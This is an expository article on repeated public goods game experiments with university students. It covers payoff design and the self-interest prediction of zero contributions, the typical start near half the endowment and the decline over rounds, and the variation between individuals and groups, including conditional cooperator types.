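# Contributions by Western University Students in Repeated Public Goods Experiments: Starting Level, Decline and Variation

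## The public goods game and what self-interest predicts

In a repeated public goods game, each member of a small group decides in each round how much money to keep and how much to put into a common fund that pays out to everyone. Students at Western universities usually start by contributing around half of their money and give less as the rounds go by. Contributions vary widely between students and between groups, and individual students range from those who give everything to those who never give.

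The public goods game is a laboratory model of the free-rider problem. A public good, such as clean air or national defence, benefits everybody whether or not they helped to pay for it, so a person who cares only about their own money does best to free ride, letting others pay. In *Public Goods*, a survey of the early experiments, Ledyard (1993) remarked that people had argued about human selfishness throughout history "on the basis of much introspection and little evidence."

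In Ledyard's simplest version of the game, four undergraduates receive $5 each. Each one privately puts some amount, from nothing to the full $5, into an envelope. The experimenter adds up the money, doubles it and splits it equally among the four. If everyone gives everything, each student ends up with $10. But a student who puts in one dollar gets only 50 cents back from it, and the other three students share the remaining $1.50.

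### A session in the laboratory

Most experiments use tokens that students later exchange for cash, and most run for about ten rounds. Apart from the computers, the procedure changed little between the 1980s and the 2000s. For *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) recruited undergraduates from introductory economics courses at the University of Michigan. They played in groups of five, with 50 tokens each per round. Every student got ten paper forms and written instructions, which the experimenter also read aloud. In each round, the students filled in one form and handed it in, and a computer printed each of them a private report of their own choice, the group's total and their own earnings. Nobody learned who else was in the group or what any other member had given. The session took about 50 minutes, and the students left with their earnings in cash.

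Andreoni's *Subjects' Instructions* (1988) presents the game to students as an investment decision. Each token a student invests in the "Individual Exchange" earns that student one cent, while each token anyone invests in the "Group Exchange" earns every group member half a cent. In one worked example, the reader invests 40 tokens in the Group Exchange and the other four members invest a total of 80, so each of the five earns 60 cents from it. The instructions don't suggest that either choice is kinder or cleverer, though they state that good investment decisions may earn students a considerable amount of money.

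Twenty years later, computers had replaced the paper forms. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) describes six sessions in Zurich with 140 undergraduates from various disciplines other than economics. Each student sat in a cubicle at a computer running z-Tree, a program Fischbacher wrote for such experiments. The groups had four members with 20 tokens each. Play began only after every student had correctly answered ten control questions about how contributions turn into earnings. Fischbacher and Gächter concluded from this that their participants understood the game, though other researchers have been less willing to make that inference. After each round, the screen showed the group's total contribution. A session lasted about 90 minutes, and students earned an average of 35 Swiss francs (roughly $30) for this game and a related task,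 including 10 francs for showing up.

Most of these details serve a purpose. Anonymity means that nobody has to fear an awkward conversation afterwards. Students see only the total, so they know that somebody held back but not who. Because they play for cash, being generous costs them money.

Experimental economists also try hard not to lie to their subjects, partly in reaction to earlier work. Around 1980 the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames ran the experiments that first provoked economists into testing free riding themselves. In one experiment, they told half of their subjects that they belonged to groups of 80, when every group had four members. Ledyard objected that nobody can know whether the subjects believed this, and that a student who expects tricks may be playing a different game from the one the experimenter intended.

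### The payoff formula

With the Zurich numbers, a student's earnings in one round are:

earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

The general formula has the same shape. Write E for the endowment (the tokens a player receives each round), g for a contribution, n for the number of players and m for the return on a contributed token. Player i then earns:

πᵢ = E − gᵢ + m × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

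The number m is the marginal per capita return, or MPCR. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, defined it as the ratio of benefit to cost when a person moves one token from the private account to the group account. In Zurich, a token was worth 1 to a student who kept it. A contributed token was worth 0.4 to each of the four group members, including the contributor, or 1.6 in total. This is a linear public goods game because each contributed token returns the same amount, however many are already in the fund. Many authors call the game the voluntary contributions mechanism.

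Here is what four players with 20 tokens each earn when they give either everything or nothing:

| What the four players do | Tokens in the fund | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | The group earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All keep everything | 0 | – | 20 | 80 |
| One gives 20, three give nothing | 20 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Three give 20, one gives nothing | 60 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| All give 20 | 80 | 32 | – | 128 |

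Everyone earns more in the bottom row than in the top one, 32 instead of 20. But as the middle row shows, a player who free rides while the other three contribute earns 44, and the contributors get 24 each.

### Why self-interest predicts zero

If the other three students give everything, a student earns 32 tokens by giving all 20 and 44 by giving nothing, so giving costs 12 tokens. If the other three give nothing, the student earns 8 by giving 20 and 20 by keeping them, and the cost is again 12. In a test question from CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, a classroom version with the same parameters, the other three give 12 tokens in total. The student then earns 12.8 by giving everything and 24.8 by giving nothing, which is also a difference of 12.

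The cost never changes because the other players' contributions add the same amount to the student's earnings whatever the student gives. Each token the student puts into the fund loses 1 and brings back 0.4, so contributing 20 tokens always costs 12. Game theorists call a choice dominant when it is the best one whatever the other players do, and giving nothing is dominant whenever the MPCR is below 1. A student who wants only money therefore does not have to guess what the others will do.

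That property makes the linear game useful as a test, and some early experiments lacked it. In Marwell and Ames's first design, unlike in the linear game, the fund's payout jumped once the group's total reached 8,000 tokens. As Ledyard pointed out, someone who thought the group was about to fall just short could make money by contributing, so contributions in that game were weak evidence against selfishness.

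The group gains from a contribution whenever the MPCR times the number of players is above 1. Here, each contributed token produces 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for the group. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) gives this condition along with the requirement that the MPCR be below 1. With four players, any MPCR between 0.25 and 1 therefore creates a conflict between self-interest and the group's interest. If the MPCR were above 1, a selfish person would contribute everything. If it were below 0.25, contributing would reduce the group's total earnings, and even an altruistic person might hesitate.

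Between those limits, a contribution gives the other players more in total than the contributor loses. In the Zurich game, a student who contributes one token gives up 0.6, and the other three players gain 1.2 in total. In Andreoni's game, with five players and an MPCR of 0.5, a student who gives up half a cent earns the others two cents in total.

This also makes it hard to compare games with different numbers of players. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the number of members from the return each member gets from a contribution, which people tend to confuse when they talk about large groups. But even with the MPCR fixed, the total return to the group changes with its size. At an MPCR of 0.3, a token produces 1.2 in a group of four and 3 in a group of ten, though the giver's sacrifice is the same in both. Ledyard noted that it seems impossible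 to vary group size while holding both the MPCR and the total return fixed.

Repeating the game for ten rounds gives self-interested players no reason to contribute if everybody knows which round is the last. This follows from backward induction, which means reasoning from the last round to the first. A student might give in an early round to encourage the others to give later, but in round ten there is no later round to influence, so a self-interested player gives nothing. In round nine, everybody expects this and knows they cannot change it, so they give nothing then either. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round. Players receive new tokens each round and cannot carry old ones over, so every round is the same game. Andreoni gave the resulting prediction as zero contributions in every round, the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no player could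 earn more by changing their own plan alone.

This second argument requires stronger assumptions about people than the first. In a single round, a selfish student gives nothing even if they know the rest of the group is generous. For the same prediction to hold over ten rounds with the same group, the student must also believe that the others are selfish and can follow the reasoning, and that they believe the same about everyone else. A selfish student who suspects that some of the others would reward early generosity could gain by giving in the early rounds. The argument also requires participants to know which round is the last. In a 1985 experiment, Mark Isaac, Kenneth McCue and Charles Plott made sure that none of their participants knew this.

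The prediction that students will contribute nothing assumes that they care only about their own money, understand the game, and do not expect to gain later from being generous. When a student contributes, at least one of these assumptions must be wrong, but the contribution alone does not show which.

### Partners and strangers

Experimenters can avoid relying on the third assumption by changing how students are grouped. In the "partners" form of the game, a student stays with the same group in every round. In the "strangers" form, the computer shuffles everyone in the session into new groups after each round. Andreoni introduced both terms in an experiment where the partners and the strangers sat in adjacent rooms and faced the same payoffs. Partners knew that their group was fixed, but not which people in the room belonged to it.

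The prediction from self-interest is sharpest for a game that people play only once, but critics of the early one-round experiments said that students need practice before they see where their interest lies. Andreoni and Croson described shuffling as an answer to this problem, because Strangers get ten rounds of practice without a lasting group in which to build a reputation.

Strangers do meet again, however. Botelho, Harrison and colleagues (2005), in *Testing Static Game Theory with Dynamic Experiments*, called random rematching the typical design and acknowledged that some subjects will share a group in more than one round. In the Zurich sessions, a student had a 72 percent chance of meeting a given member of the first group again. Andreoni's instructions told strangers that the chance of being grouped with anyone more than once was very small. That was wrong, because with 20 students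 in groups of five, each student is grouped with four of the 19 others every round, and so meets any given person about twice on average over ten rounds. The mistake probably did little harm, since students who cannot recognise one another cannot respond to a particular person's earlier contributions, and those who believed the instructions had no reason to try.

### Stylised findings and student subjects

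Economists call regularities like those in these experiments stylised facts. Nicholas Kaldor coined the phrase in 1961, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Stylized Facts in the Social Sciences* (2022). He wanted theorists to be free to "concentrate on broad tendencies, ignoring individual detail" and then look for a hypothesis to explain them. The sociologist Hirschman (2016), in *Stylized Facts in the Social Sciences*, compared stylised facts to the phenomena that natural scientists try to explain, but warned that stylised facts come with far fewer guarantees of stability. One group whose contributions rise over ten rounds does not refute the claim that contributions usually fall, though a long run of such groups would.

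Kaldor's approach suits the starting level and the decline, which are facts about averages. It suits the third finding, variation, poorly because that finding is about differences between individuals. A theory could reproduce the average curve perfectly by assuming that all students are identical and moderately generous, and still be wrong about nearly every student.

Students became the usual subjects mainly because they were convenient. They live near the laboratory, have free afternoons and will take part for less money than most professionals would, and a researcher at another university can find a similar group to repeat the experiment. How well they represent other people is a separate question. Marwell and Ames, who used high-school pupils, also chose young people because the $5 or so at stake would mean more to them. Isaac and colleagues, who wanted groups of up to 100 people, recruited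 volunteers from microeconomics classes at Indiana University and the University of Arizona. To keep costs down, they rewarded them in 77 of their 87 experiments with extra credit worth up to three points on the final grade.

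## How average contributions start and fall

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, researchers disagreed about how serious free riding was. Those who asked people for a single decision found that they contributed about half their money, while those who asked the same people repeatedly found that contributions collapsed within a few rounds.

### One decision or several

For a study published in 1979, Marwell and Ames recruited 256 high-school students aged 15 to 17, put them into 64 groups of four and ran the experiment by post and telephone. Each student went over written instructions with an experimenter by phone. In a second call a day or so later, the student made a single decision about how to divide their tokens between a private exchange and a group exchange. On average, the students put about 57 percent of the tokens into the group exchange. Some of them held enough tokens to trigger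 a jump in the group exchange's payout on their own, which gave them a selfish reason to contribute. Without those students, the average was 41 percent.

In 1980 Marwell and Ames published a version without the large jump in payouts. The students contributed an average of 113 tokens, about half of what they had. Payouts still rose in small steps, which left some selfish reason to contribute, but Ledyard calculated that self-interest could justify contributing at most 54 tokens. In 1981 Marwell and Ames reported that only graduate students in economics at Wisconsin contributed significantly less.

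Economists suspected that the sociologists had made a mistake, and two teams set out to find free riding by repeating the game. *Public Goods Provision in an Experimental Environment* (Isaac, McCue and Plott, 1982) described nine experiments, most with ten people. In each round, participants wrote down how much money they would give towards units of a public good that cost $1.30 each. The game was nonlinear because every further unit was worth slightly less to them than the one before. Ten participants together gained about $3.50 from the first unit but only $1.30 from the 24th, so the group did best by buying 23 or 24 units. A selfish participant still had no reason to give, since each dollar contributed returned at most 34 cents to the giver.

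In the first round, the groups bought an average of 8.8 units, about 38 percent of the best amount, but earned about 50 percent of the largest possible gain because the first units were worth the most. By the fifth round, they bought only 2.1 units, or 9 percent of the best amount. Ledyard also gives their share of the possible gain in that round as 9 percent, which looks low given the higher value of the first units. One of the nine experiments used sociology students from Pasadena City College, and their contributions fell much as the economics students' did.

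Researchers have described how cooperative a group was both by the percentage of tokens it contributed and by the percentage of the maximum earnings it received, and the two are easy to confuse. In a linear game, a group that contributes half of its tokens gets half of the possible gain, but more than half of the maximum earnings. In the Zurich game, if all four students give 10 of their 20 tokens, each earns 26, which is 81 percent of the maximum of 32.

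The second team, Kim and Walker (1984), in *The free rider problem*, listed nine features of earlier experiments that might have hidden free riding, and designed a game without them. Their groups had five people, but they tried to make participants think there were 100, the sort of deception Ledyard objected to. The groups earned 41 percent of the maximum payoff in the first round and 11 percent by the third. In a summary of the early studies, Ledyard also listed Kim and Walker's contributions as 68 percent in the first round and 8 percent in the last. But the figures he listed as contributions for Isaac, McCue and Plott are payoff shares, so it is hard to know which measure he used for Kim and Walker.

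Both teams had changed more than the number of rounds. Their participants also faced falling returns, had no fixed stock of tokens for each round and did not know when the game would end. Weak incentives cannot fully explain the collapse in contributions. In 1977, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and two colleagues had groups of eight make a single all-or-nothing choice in a game where each dollar given up returned about 16 cents to every member. Even without discussing the problem, 31 percent contributed. Isaac, McCue and Plott offered some of their participants twice that return, yet contributions still ended up lower. Ledyard concluded that repetition was probably responsible, but noted that the experiment could not show why.

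The two sides therefore disagreed less than they seemed to. Isaac, McCue and Plott's participants at first contributed about as much as Marwell and Ames's had, but researchers still had to explain why the contributions then fell.

### What happens at different rates of return

In 1984 Isaac, Walker and Thomas published one of the first experiments designed to reconcile these results. They used the linear game with undergraduates at the University of Arizona, who sat at computer terminals and knew there would be exactly ten rounds. Students earned one cent for each token they kept. The groups had either four or ten members, and the MPCR was either 0.3 or 0.75, which made four combinations. The researchers also compared newcomers with students who had played a similar game before.

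The students contributed these percentages of their tokens:

| Round | All groups | MPCR 0.3 | MPCR 0.75 | Newcomers | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 43 | 60 | 53 | 49 |
| 2 | 47 | 35 | 59 | 53 | 41 |
| 3 | 44 | 28 | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| 4 | 47 | 32 | 63 | 50 | 45 |
| 5 | 47 | 26 | 67 | 55 | 38 |
| 6 | 38 | 25 | 51 | 43 | 33 |
| 7 | 41 | 20 | 61 | 50 | 31 |
| 8 | 35 | 17 | 53 | 41 | 30 |
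| 9 | 36 | 20 | 52 | 39 | 33 |
| 10 | 37 | 17 | 57 | 44 | 30 |
| Average | 42 | 26 | 58 | 47 | 37 |

The overall average fell from 51 to 37 percent, but almost all of the decline came from the groups with the lower return. At an MPCR of 0.3, contributions dropped from 43 to 17 percent. At 0.75, they were 60 percent in the first round, 67 percent in the fifth and 57 percent in the last. A selfish student should give nothing in either case, but giving away a token costs 0.25 cents at the higher return and 0.7 cents at the lower one, and the students evidently responded to the difference.

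Students did not always respond to the marginal per capita return (MPCR) straight away. Among experienced students in groups of ten, those with a low MPCR contributed 46 percent in the first round and those with a high MPCR contributed 44 percent. Ledyard thought this might reflect the randomness of people's first choices more than the effect of the MPCR.

Experienced students, who had already played a similar game, began only four points below newcomers but finished 14 points below them. Isaac, Walker and Thomas did not consider their evidence on experience statistically conclusive, and Marwell and Ames had found no significant effect in their own game. If experience does matter, it seems to affect how quickly students reduce their contributions more than where they start.

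Other experimenters have confirmed that a higher MPCR raises contributions. Kim and Walker raised the MPCR twice during their experiment, from about 0.02 to 0.05 and then to 0.07, and contributions rose significantly each time. Jamie Brown-Kruse and David Hummels compared MPCRs of 0.3 and 0.5 in groups of four and also found larger contributions at the higher MPCR.

### Larger groups do not always give less

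In Isaac, Walker and Thomas's experiment, groups of ten contributed more than groups of four when the MPCR was 0.3, averaging 33 percent of their tokens compared with 19 percent. When the MPCR was 0.75, both contributed almost the same share, 59 and 57 percent.

Increasing group size did reduce contributions when it also reduced each person's return. In two of the four combinations, a contributed token produced three cents for the group. Dividing this among four people gave an MPCR of 0.75, and students contributed 57 percent. Dividing it among ten gave an MPCR of 0.3, and they contributed 33 percent.

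Experiments with up to 100 students per group departed even further from the usual expectation. Isaac, Walker and Williams found that groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of four and ten at an MPCR of 0.3, while group size made no significant difference at 0.75. Within the large groups, contributions no longer depended on which of the two MPCRs applied, and they did not decline noticeably over the ten rounds.

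Unlike students in ordinary groups, those in these large groups usually had several days for each round, logged in when it suited them and earned extra credit instead of cash. If a student missed a round, the computer recorded a contribution of zero, which should have lowered the average. To see whether the lack of cash explained the result, the researchers ran three groups of 40 for money, each in a single sitting, for about $900 per group. Those groups contributed slightly more than the ones playing for credit.

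Isaac, Walker and Williams suggested that students might care whether enough people contribute for the contributors to benefit. With an MPCR of 0.3, once four people give everything, they each earn more than if nobody had contributed, because four times 0.3 is more than 1. That requires everyone in a group of four but only one person in ten in a group of 40, and a student may expect that many to contribute. The researchers then reduced the MPCR to 0.03 in groups of 40, so that 34 people would have to give everything for contributors to benefit. The students gave about as little as people in groups of four with an MPCR of 0.3.

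That result fits the idea well, but simple generosity could also explain it. At an MPCR of 0.3, a token given is worth a total of 0.9 to the other members in a group of four and 11.7 in a group of 40. Someone who cares about the total benefit to others would therefore give more in the larger group. Ledyard raised another possibility, that experiments of this kind are not very sensitive to the incentives researchers provide.

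### Evidence from many experiments

A single laboratory cannot show how general the decline is, but Ledyard surveyed about 40 papers. He listed 19 things that might affect contributions and judged how strong the evidence was for each. He rated the evidence as strong and apparently repeatable for only four findings: a higher MPCR and communication between players raise contributions, repetition lowers them, and the number of players makes no difference.

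Ledyard considered the other effects weaker or unknown. Thresholds, similar players and friendship seemed to increase contributions, while experience and training in economics seemed to reduce them. Ledyard thought nobody had yet measured any effect of altruism, effort or attitudes to risk. The list summarized what experimenters appeared to agree on in the early 1990s, but its entry for group size already fitted poorly with the experiments on groups of 40 and 100.

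The entry for repetition rested on more evidence. Ledyard cited ten studies of games without a threshold in which contributions fell significantly, including the small-group experiments by Isaac and his co-authors. Besides the large groups, the main exception was Palfrey and Prisbrey's *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments* (1993), in which the value of a kept token to each player changed randomly after every decision, so that contributing was sometimes the selfish choice and sometimes not. Participants free rode more than those in the usual games, and their contributions hardly fell over time. Because students in that game have to reconsider the payoffs before each decision, the results are a poor guide to what happens when students face the same choice ten times in a row.

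*Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003), published ten years after Ledyard's first draft, relied on a meta-analysis, a statistical analysis of results from many studies, rather than a surveyor's judgement. Zelmer selected 27 studies that met fixed criteria from 349 that were potentially relevant. The selected studies covered 711 groups, and Zelmer used regression to estimate how features of each experiment affected a group's average level of cooperation.

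The results supported Ledyard on the MPCR and communication. Zelmer also found higher contributions when groups stayed together, when the instructions framed contributing positively and when the participants were children. Contributions were lower when players had unequal endowments, when they had played before and when the experimenter asked them beforehand what they expected others to do. Zelmer does not list group size among the significant effects. Because the analysis concerns average cooperation, it gives little information about how contributions change from round to round.

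The largest collection of data on how average contributions start and fall comes from Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*. They searched an academic database in 2014 and again in 2017, and followed up references in reviews and in the papers they found. They kept only linear games that lasted at least five rounds, with anonymous contributions and the same endowment and return for every player. They excluded games with thresholds, punishment, rewards or communication, so the data often came from the control condition of an experiment about something else.

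Many papers gave their results only as graphs, so Burton-Chellew and West used software to read off the average for each round. They counted results from the same treatment in the same place as one case. This left 237 standard games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. Groups ranged from two to 100 members, and the MPCR ranged from 0.02 to 0.8.

Across these games, people contributed an average of 49 percent in the first round (95 percent confidence interval 47 to 51 percent). Contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round (interval about 2.2 to 2.6). They fell faster in smaller groups and at lower MPCRs, in line with what Isaac, Walker and Thomas had seen at their two rates of return. Burton-Chellew and West then used these differences in speed to test explanations of the decline.

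The narrow interval around 49 percent describes the average game, and a new group of four students could easily start far from it. The collection also includes people other than Western students. A few of the studies took place outside the laboratory, and the researchers did not analyse results by country. Twenty studies were flawed for their purposes, with problems such as missing rounds or participants who had played before, but leaving these studies out did not change the main conclusions.

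### The shape of the decline

There are nine steps from the first round to the tenth, so a fall of 2.4 points a round adds up to 21.6 points. Starting from 49 percent, the average would be about 27 percent in round ten. If the slope were at either end of its confidence interval, the result would be between 25 and 29 percent. Individual experiments with the linear game depart from this in both directions:

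| Games | Round 1 (%) | Round 10 (%) | Average fall per round (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac, Walker and Thomas, MPCR 0.75 | 60 | 57 | 0.3 |
| Isaac, Walker and Thomas, MPCR 0.3 | 43 | 17 | 2.9 |
| Andreoni, fixed groups of five, MPCR 0.5 | 48 | 12 | 4.1 |
| Burton-Chellew and West, 237 games | 49 | 27 (implied) | 2.4 |

A straight line describes the decline only roughly. In Isaac, Walker and Thomas's low-return groups, contributions fell from 43 to 28 percent in the first three rounds, reached 17 percent in round eight and then barely moved. By contrast, contributions in Andreoni's fixed groups were still 37 percent in round five and 27 percent in round nine, then dropped to 12 percent in the last round.

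A sudden drop in the last round is less dependable than the gradual decline. One would expect such a drop if everyone knew which round was the last and some students had been giving to keep the others generous. Isaac, Walker and Thomas's students also knew which round was the last, but their overall average rose slightly in that round, from 36 to 37 percent. It fell by three points in the low-return groups and rose by five in the high-return groups.

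The straight-line decline also cannot continue for long. At 2.4 points a round, contributions would reach zero by round 22, and well before that they would be lower than in almost any experiment. Ledyard remarked that even economists who tried hard could not push ordinary voluntary contributions much below 10 percent, though groups did even worse when any one member could veto the result.

By the tenth round, most of the usual strategic reasons for giving no longer apply. Isaac, Walker and Thomas guessed that the people who still contributed were not completely selfish, but admitted that some might still have been learning the game or might not have noticed that the last round was different. Contributions often jump back up when an experimenter unexpectedly restarts the game, so the low level at the end is not necessarily permanent.

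An average contribution of 17 percent could mean that every student gives a little, or that one in six gives everything and the rest give nothing. The average can therefore decline smoothly even when individual students change their contributions abruptly.

### Whether the starting level has changed

The experiments behind these averages span several decades, and students in the 2010s might have been more or less cooperative than students in the 1970s. Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, studied American experiments conducted between 1956 and 2017 and found that cooperation had risen slightly. Their data covered more than 63,000 participants, according to VU Amsterdam, where Spadaro worked. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China*, later found a larger rise in China from 1999 to 2019.

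By contrast, the historical study *Replication in experimental economics* (Vallois and Jullien, 2017) found that average contributions in public goods experiments fell over the decades. It collected the average contribution in the control condition of 66 papers published between 1979 and 2015. The typical average was 50 to 55 percent in the 1980s and 30 to 35 percent by the 2010s. Results from the same period still differed by about 30 percentage points, so the year of publication explained only a small part of the variation.

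These two findings cover different sets of games. Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues included other social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate. According to their *Supplementary Materials*, they used the overall cooperation rate in each experiment, which for a public goods game was the average percentage of the endowment contributed. Vallois and Jullien included only public goods games, but accepted ones with thresholds and falling returns. Neither team measured the first round separately.

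The average over a whole session depends on the number of rounds, so it can show a trend across experiments even when the starting level has not changed. If students always begin at 49 percent and give 2.4 points less each round, the average is 49 percent in a one-round experiment, 38 percent over ten rounds and 32 percent over fifteen. Marwell and Ames's early studies had only one round, and repetition later became standard, so part of the fall that Vallois and Jullien found may reflect longer games.

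Vallois and Jullien suspected that changes in experimental practice were important. Early researchers often wanted to show that people did not free ride, while later ones wanted to test remedies for free riding, which look more impressive when the control group contributes little. Control conditions also became more alike as researchers copied one another's group sizes and returns. Vallois and Jullien acknowledged an exception to the first explanation. Ernst Fehr and his co-authors tested remedies such as punishment but still reported contributions of around 50 percent in their control conditions.

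Average first-round contributions show little sign of a large shift over time. They were 51 percent among Isaac, Walker and Thomas's students in the early 1980s and about 50 percent among Andreoni's a few years later. The average for the 237 games, from papers published up to 2017, is 49 percent.

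## How much people, groups and rounds differ

A first-round average near half does not mean that most students give half. Students tend to choose nothing, everything or a round number in between, often half. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pooled 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in published linear games. They counted how many people gave at most a tenth of their endowment in the first round, how many gave at least nine-tenths, and how many fell in between:

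| Length of game | At most 10% of endowment | In between | At least 90% of endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 rounds | 14% of people | 75% | 12% |
| 10 rounds | 16% | 45% | 39% |
| 20 rounds | 23% | 51% | 26% |
| 30 rounds | 9% | 49% | 43% |
| All games | 14% | 58% | 28% |

Nobody had seen anyone else's choice yet, so the differences between the rows must come from who took part and how the experimenters set up the game. The 7-round games differ from the others. Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016), in *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, ran them over the internet with 1,110 people from the general population, in groups of 10, 40 or 100.

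By the last round, far fewer students can have made large contributions. In Andreoni's fixed groups, the average had fallen to 12 percent in round ten, so at most 12 percent of those students can have given everything, and at most 24 percent can have given half or more. Among the ten-round players in the pooled data, Hausladen and colleagues found many who began near the full endowment and ended at zero. Some dropped to zero in a single step, while others declined gradually and reached it near the end.

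### Differences between people

In Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment in Zurich, average contributions fell in a similar pattern in all six sessions. But the 140 students' individual averages over the ten rounds ranged from 0 to 20 tokens, the whole endowment. Most students averaged less than ten tokens, and 14 percent gave nothing in any round. The session averages don't show these differences because each one combines 20 or 24 people.

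Ashley, Ball and Eckel (2010), in *Motives for Giving*, measured the spread in Isaac and Walker's data on group size, in which 84 students made 20 decisions each. The average contribution was 36 percent of the endowment, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. Choices spread evenly between nothing and the whole endowment would have had a standard deviation of only about 29 points, so the students' choices were clustered towards the two ends. First-round choices also had a standard deviation of 37 points, so students differed this much before they had any experience of one another.

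Some of the later differences could arise because students had different experiences. Ashley and colleagues therefore used a regression that controlled for the rate of return, the size of the group, the student's own last two contributions and how far the student had been above or below the rest of the group. About 39 percent of the students still gave significantly more or less than the model's baseline. They found almost exactly the same share in data from another experiment that Andreoni had run with 80 students.

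### Changes from one round to the next

Few students' contributions decline as smoothly as the average does. In the Isaac and Walker data, contributions fell by an average of 3 points a round, but the standard deviation of the changes was 32 points. In a typical round, many students therefore raised or lowered their contributions by a large amount, and most of these changes cancelled out in the average.

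Even so, what a student gave in one round was related to what they gave in the next, with an implied correlation of roughly 0.6. This estimate comes from the standard deviation of the changes between rounds, which would have been about 52 points if successive choices had been unrelated but was actually smaller. Part of the correlation arises because some sessions paid a higher return than others.

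Isaac, McCue and Plott noticed that a participant sometimes suddenly gave more than in the previous round. They called this pulsing and suspected it might be an attempt to get the others to cooperate.

With the Zurich payoffs, a student who raises their contribution from 2 tokens to 15 loses 7.8 tokens in that round and increases each other member's earnings by 5.2. To recover the loss, the student needs the other three to give about 20 more tokens in total in later rounds than they otherwise would have, because the student gets back 0.4 from each of those tokens. The other members also can't tell from a rise of 13 in the total whether one student gave much more or several each gave a little more.

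A jump in someone's contribution could just as well be a mistake, an experiment or a change of mood as an attempt to win over the group. The last is very unlikely in a strangers game, where groups are reshuffled every round.

### Why groups under the same rules drift apart

Small groups start at different levels partly by chance. In the Isaac and Walker data, the average first contribution was 44 percent. With a standard deviation of 37 points between individuals, the averages of randomly formed groups of four would have a standard deviation of about 19 points. Roughly a third of such groups would start below 26 percent or above 63 percent. For groups of 100, the standard deviation would be less than 4 points.

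Groups can also start at the same level and then diverge. In a hypothetical example, two groups have four members each, and everyone has 20 tokens. Three members of each group are matchers, who give whatever the other three members gave on average in the previous round. The fourth member never gives anything in group A and always gives 18 tokens in group B. The matchers start by giving 12 tokens each in group A and 6 each in group B, so the average in both groups is 9.

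In round two, each matcher in group A has seen contributions of 12, 12 and 0, and gives 8. Each matcher in group B has seen 6, 6 and 18, and gives 10. The groups continue like this:

| Round | Each matcher in A gives | Average in A | Each matcher in B gives | Average in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 4 | 12.7 | 14 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 15.6 | 16.2 |
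| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 17.8 |

The six matchers follow the same rule, and those in group A even started out more generous. One different member is enough to move the groups in opposite directions. The average across both groups stays at 9 tokens in every round, so a graph of it would be a flat line that hides both changes.

### Sorting people by how they respond to the group

To find out whether real groups work like this, researchers have to identify the types of people in them. In *Conditional Cooperation and Group Dynamics*, Houser and Kurzban (2003) changed the game so they could watch each person respond to the others many times. They recruited 84 University of Arizona undergraduates, who played in groups of four with 50 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.5.

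All four members first chose a contribution at the same time. They then took turns seeing the group's current total and changing their own contribution if they wished. After each turn the game had a 5 percent chance of ending, and only the contributions standing at that moment determined earnings. The researchers drew the game lengths in advance, and they ranged from 8 to 38 decisions. Students played at least seven games, each with a new group.

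Average contributions fell from 60 percent of the endowment to about 35 percent, but groups varied widely. Houser and Kurzban chose two contrasting groups as examples. In one, contributions fell from about 150 of the group's 200 tokens to zero within 19 rounds and stayed close to zero. In the other, they reached the full 200 by the fifth round and stayed there until the end.

For each student, the researchers plotted every contribution after the first against the average the student had just seen the others giving, and fitted a straight line. The position of the line relative to 25 tokens, half the endowment, determined the student's type:

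| Type | The fitted line | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Free rider | Lies below 25 throughout | 17 (20%) |
| Cooperator | Lies at or above 25 throughout | 11 (13%) |
| Conditional cooperator | Rises and crosses 25 | 53 (63%) |
| None of these | Falls and crosses 25 | 3 (4%) |

Only three students fitted no type, but the rule leaves few patterns of giving unclassified. A student who always gives 24 tokens counts as a free rider, though free riding normally means giving nothing. Someone whose line climbs only from 20 to 30 tokens counts as a conditional cooperator. Houser and Kurzban acknowledged that the cut-off at half was arbitrary, but defended it by showing that conditional cooperators gave, on average, close to what the others gave, which the rule did not require.

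A fitted line also leaves out much of the variation in a student's contributions. One student whose contributions roughly matched the others' gave 18 tokens on one occasion and 43 on another, although the others averaged 25 both times. A contribution counted only if the game ended before the student's next turn, which happened roughly one time in five, so students risked less money by changing their minds than in the standard game.

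Some sessions had time for up to three extra games, which Houser and Kurzban used to check whether people stayed the same type. The 35 conditional cooperators who played them responded to their groups almost exactly as before. The 12 free riders still gave less than the people around them, but they responded much more to what others gave. For each extra token the others gave on average, a free rider gave an estimated 0.23 tokens more in the first seven games and 0.87 more in the extra games. The 11 cooperators also moved towards conditional cooperation, but generally still gave more than the others.

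*The stability of conditional cooperation* reports nearly the opposite, from an experiment that classified people by the strategies they chose. Of the 35 people who began with a selfish strategy, 27 chose it most often in the last five rounds. Of the 54 who began by matching the others exactly, only 16 chose exact matching most often in those rounds. The two results may differ mainly because the studies use different definitions. A person who goes from matching the others to giving slightly less has abandoned exact matching, but would probably still be a conditional cooperator under Houser and Kurzban's rule.

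Houser and Kurzban then gave each group 0 points for every free rider, 1 for every conditional cooperator and 2 for every cooperator. Each additional point was associated with about 21 more tokens in the group's final total, out of a possible 200. This result is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same seven games to classify the students. The extra games are a fairer test, because they had classified the students from earlier play with other people. In those games, each additional point was associated with about 25 more tokens.

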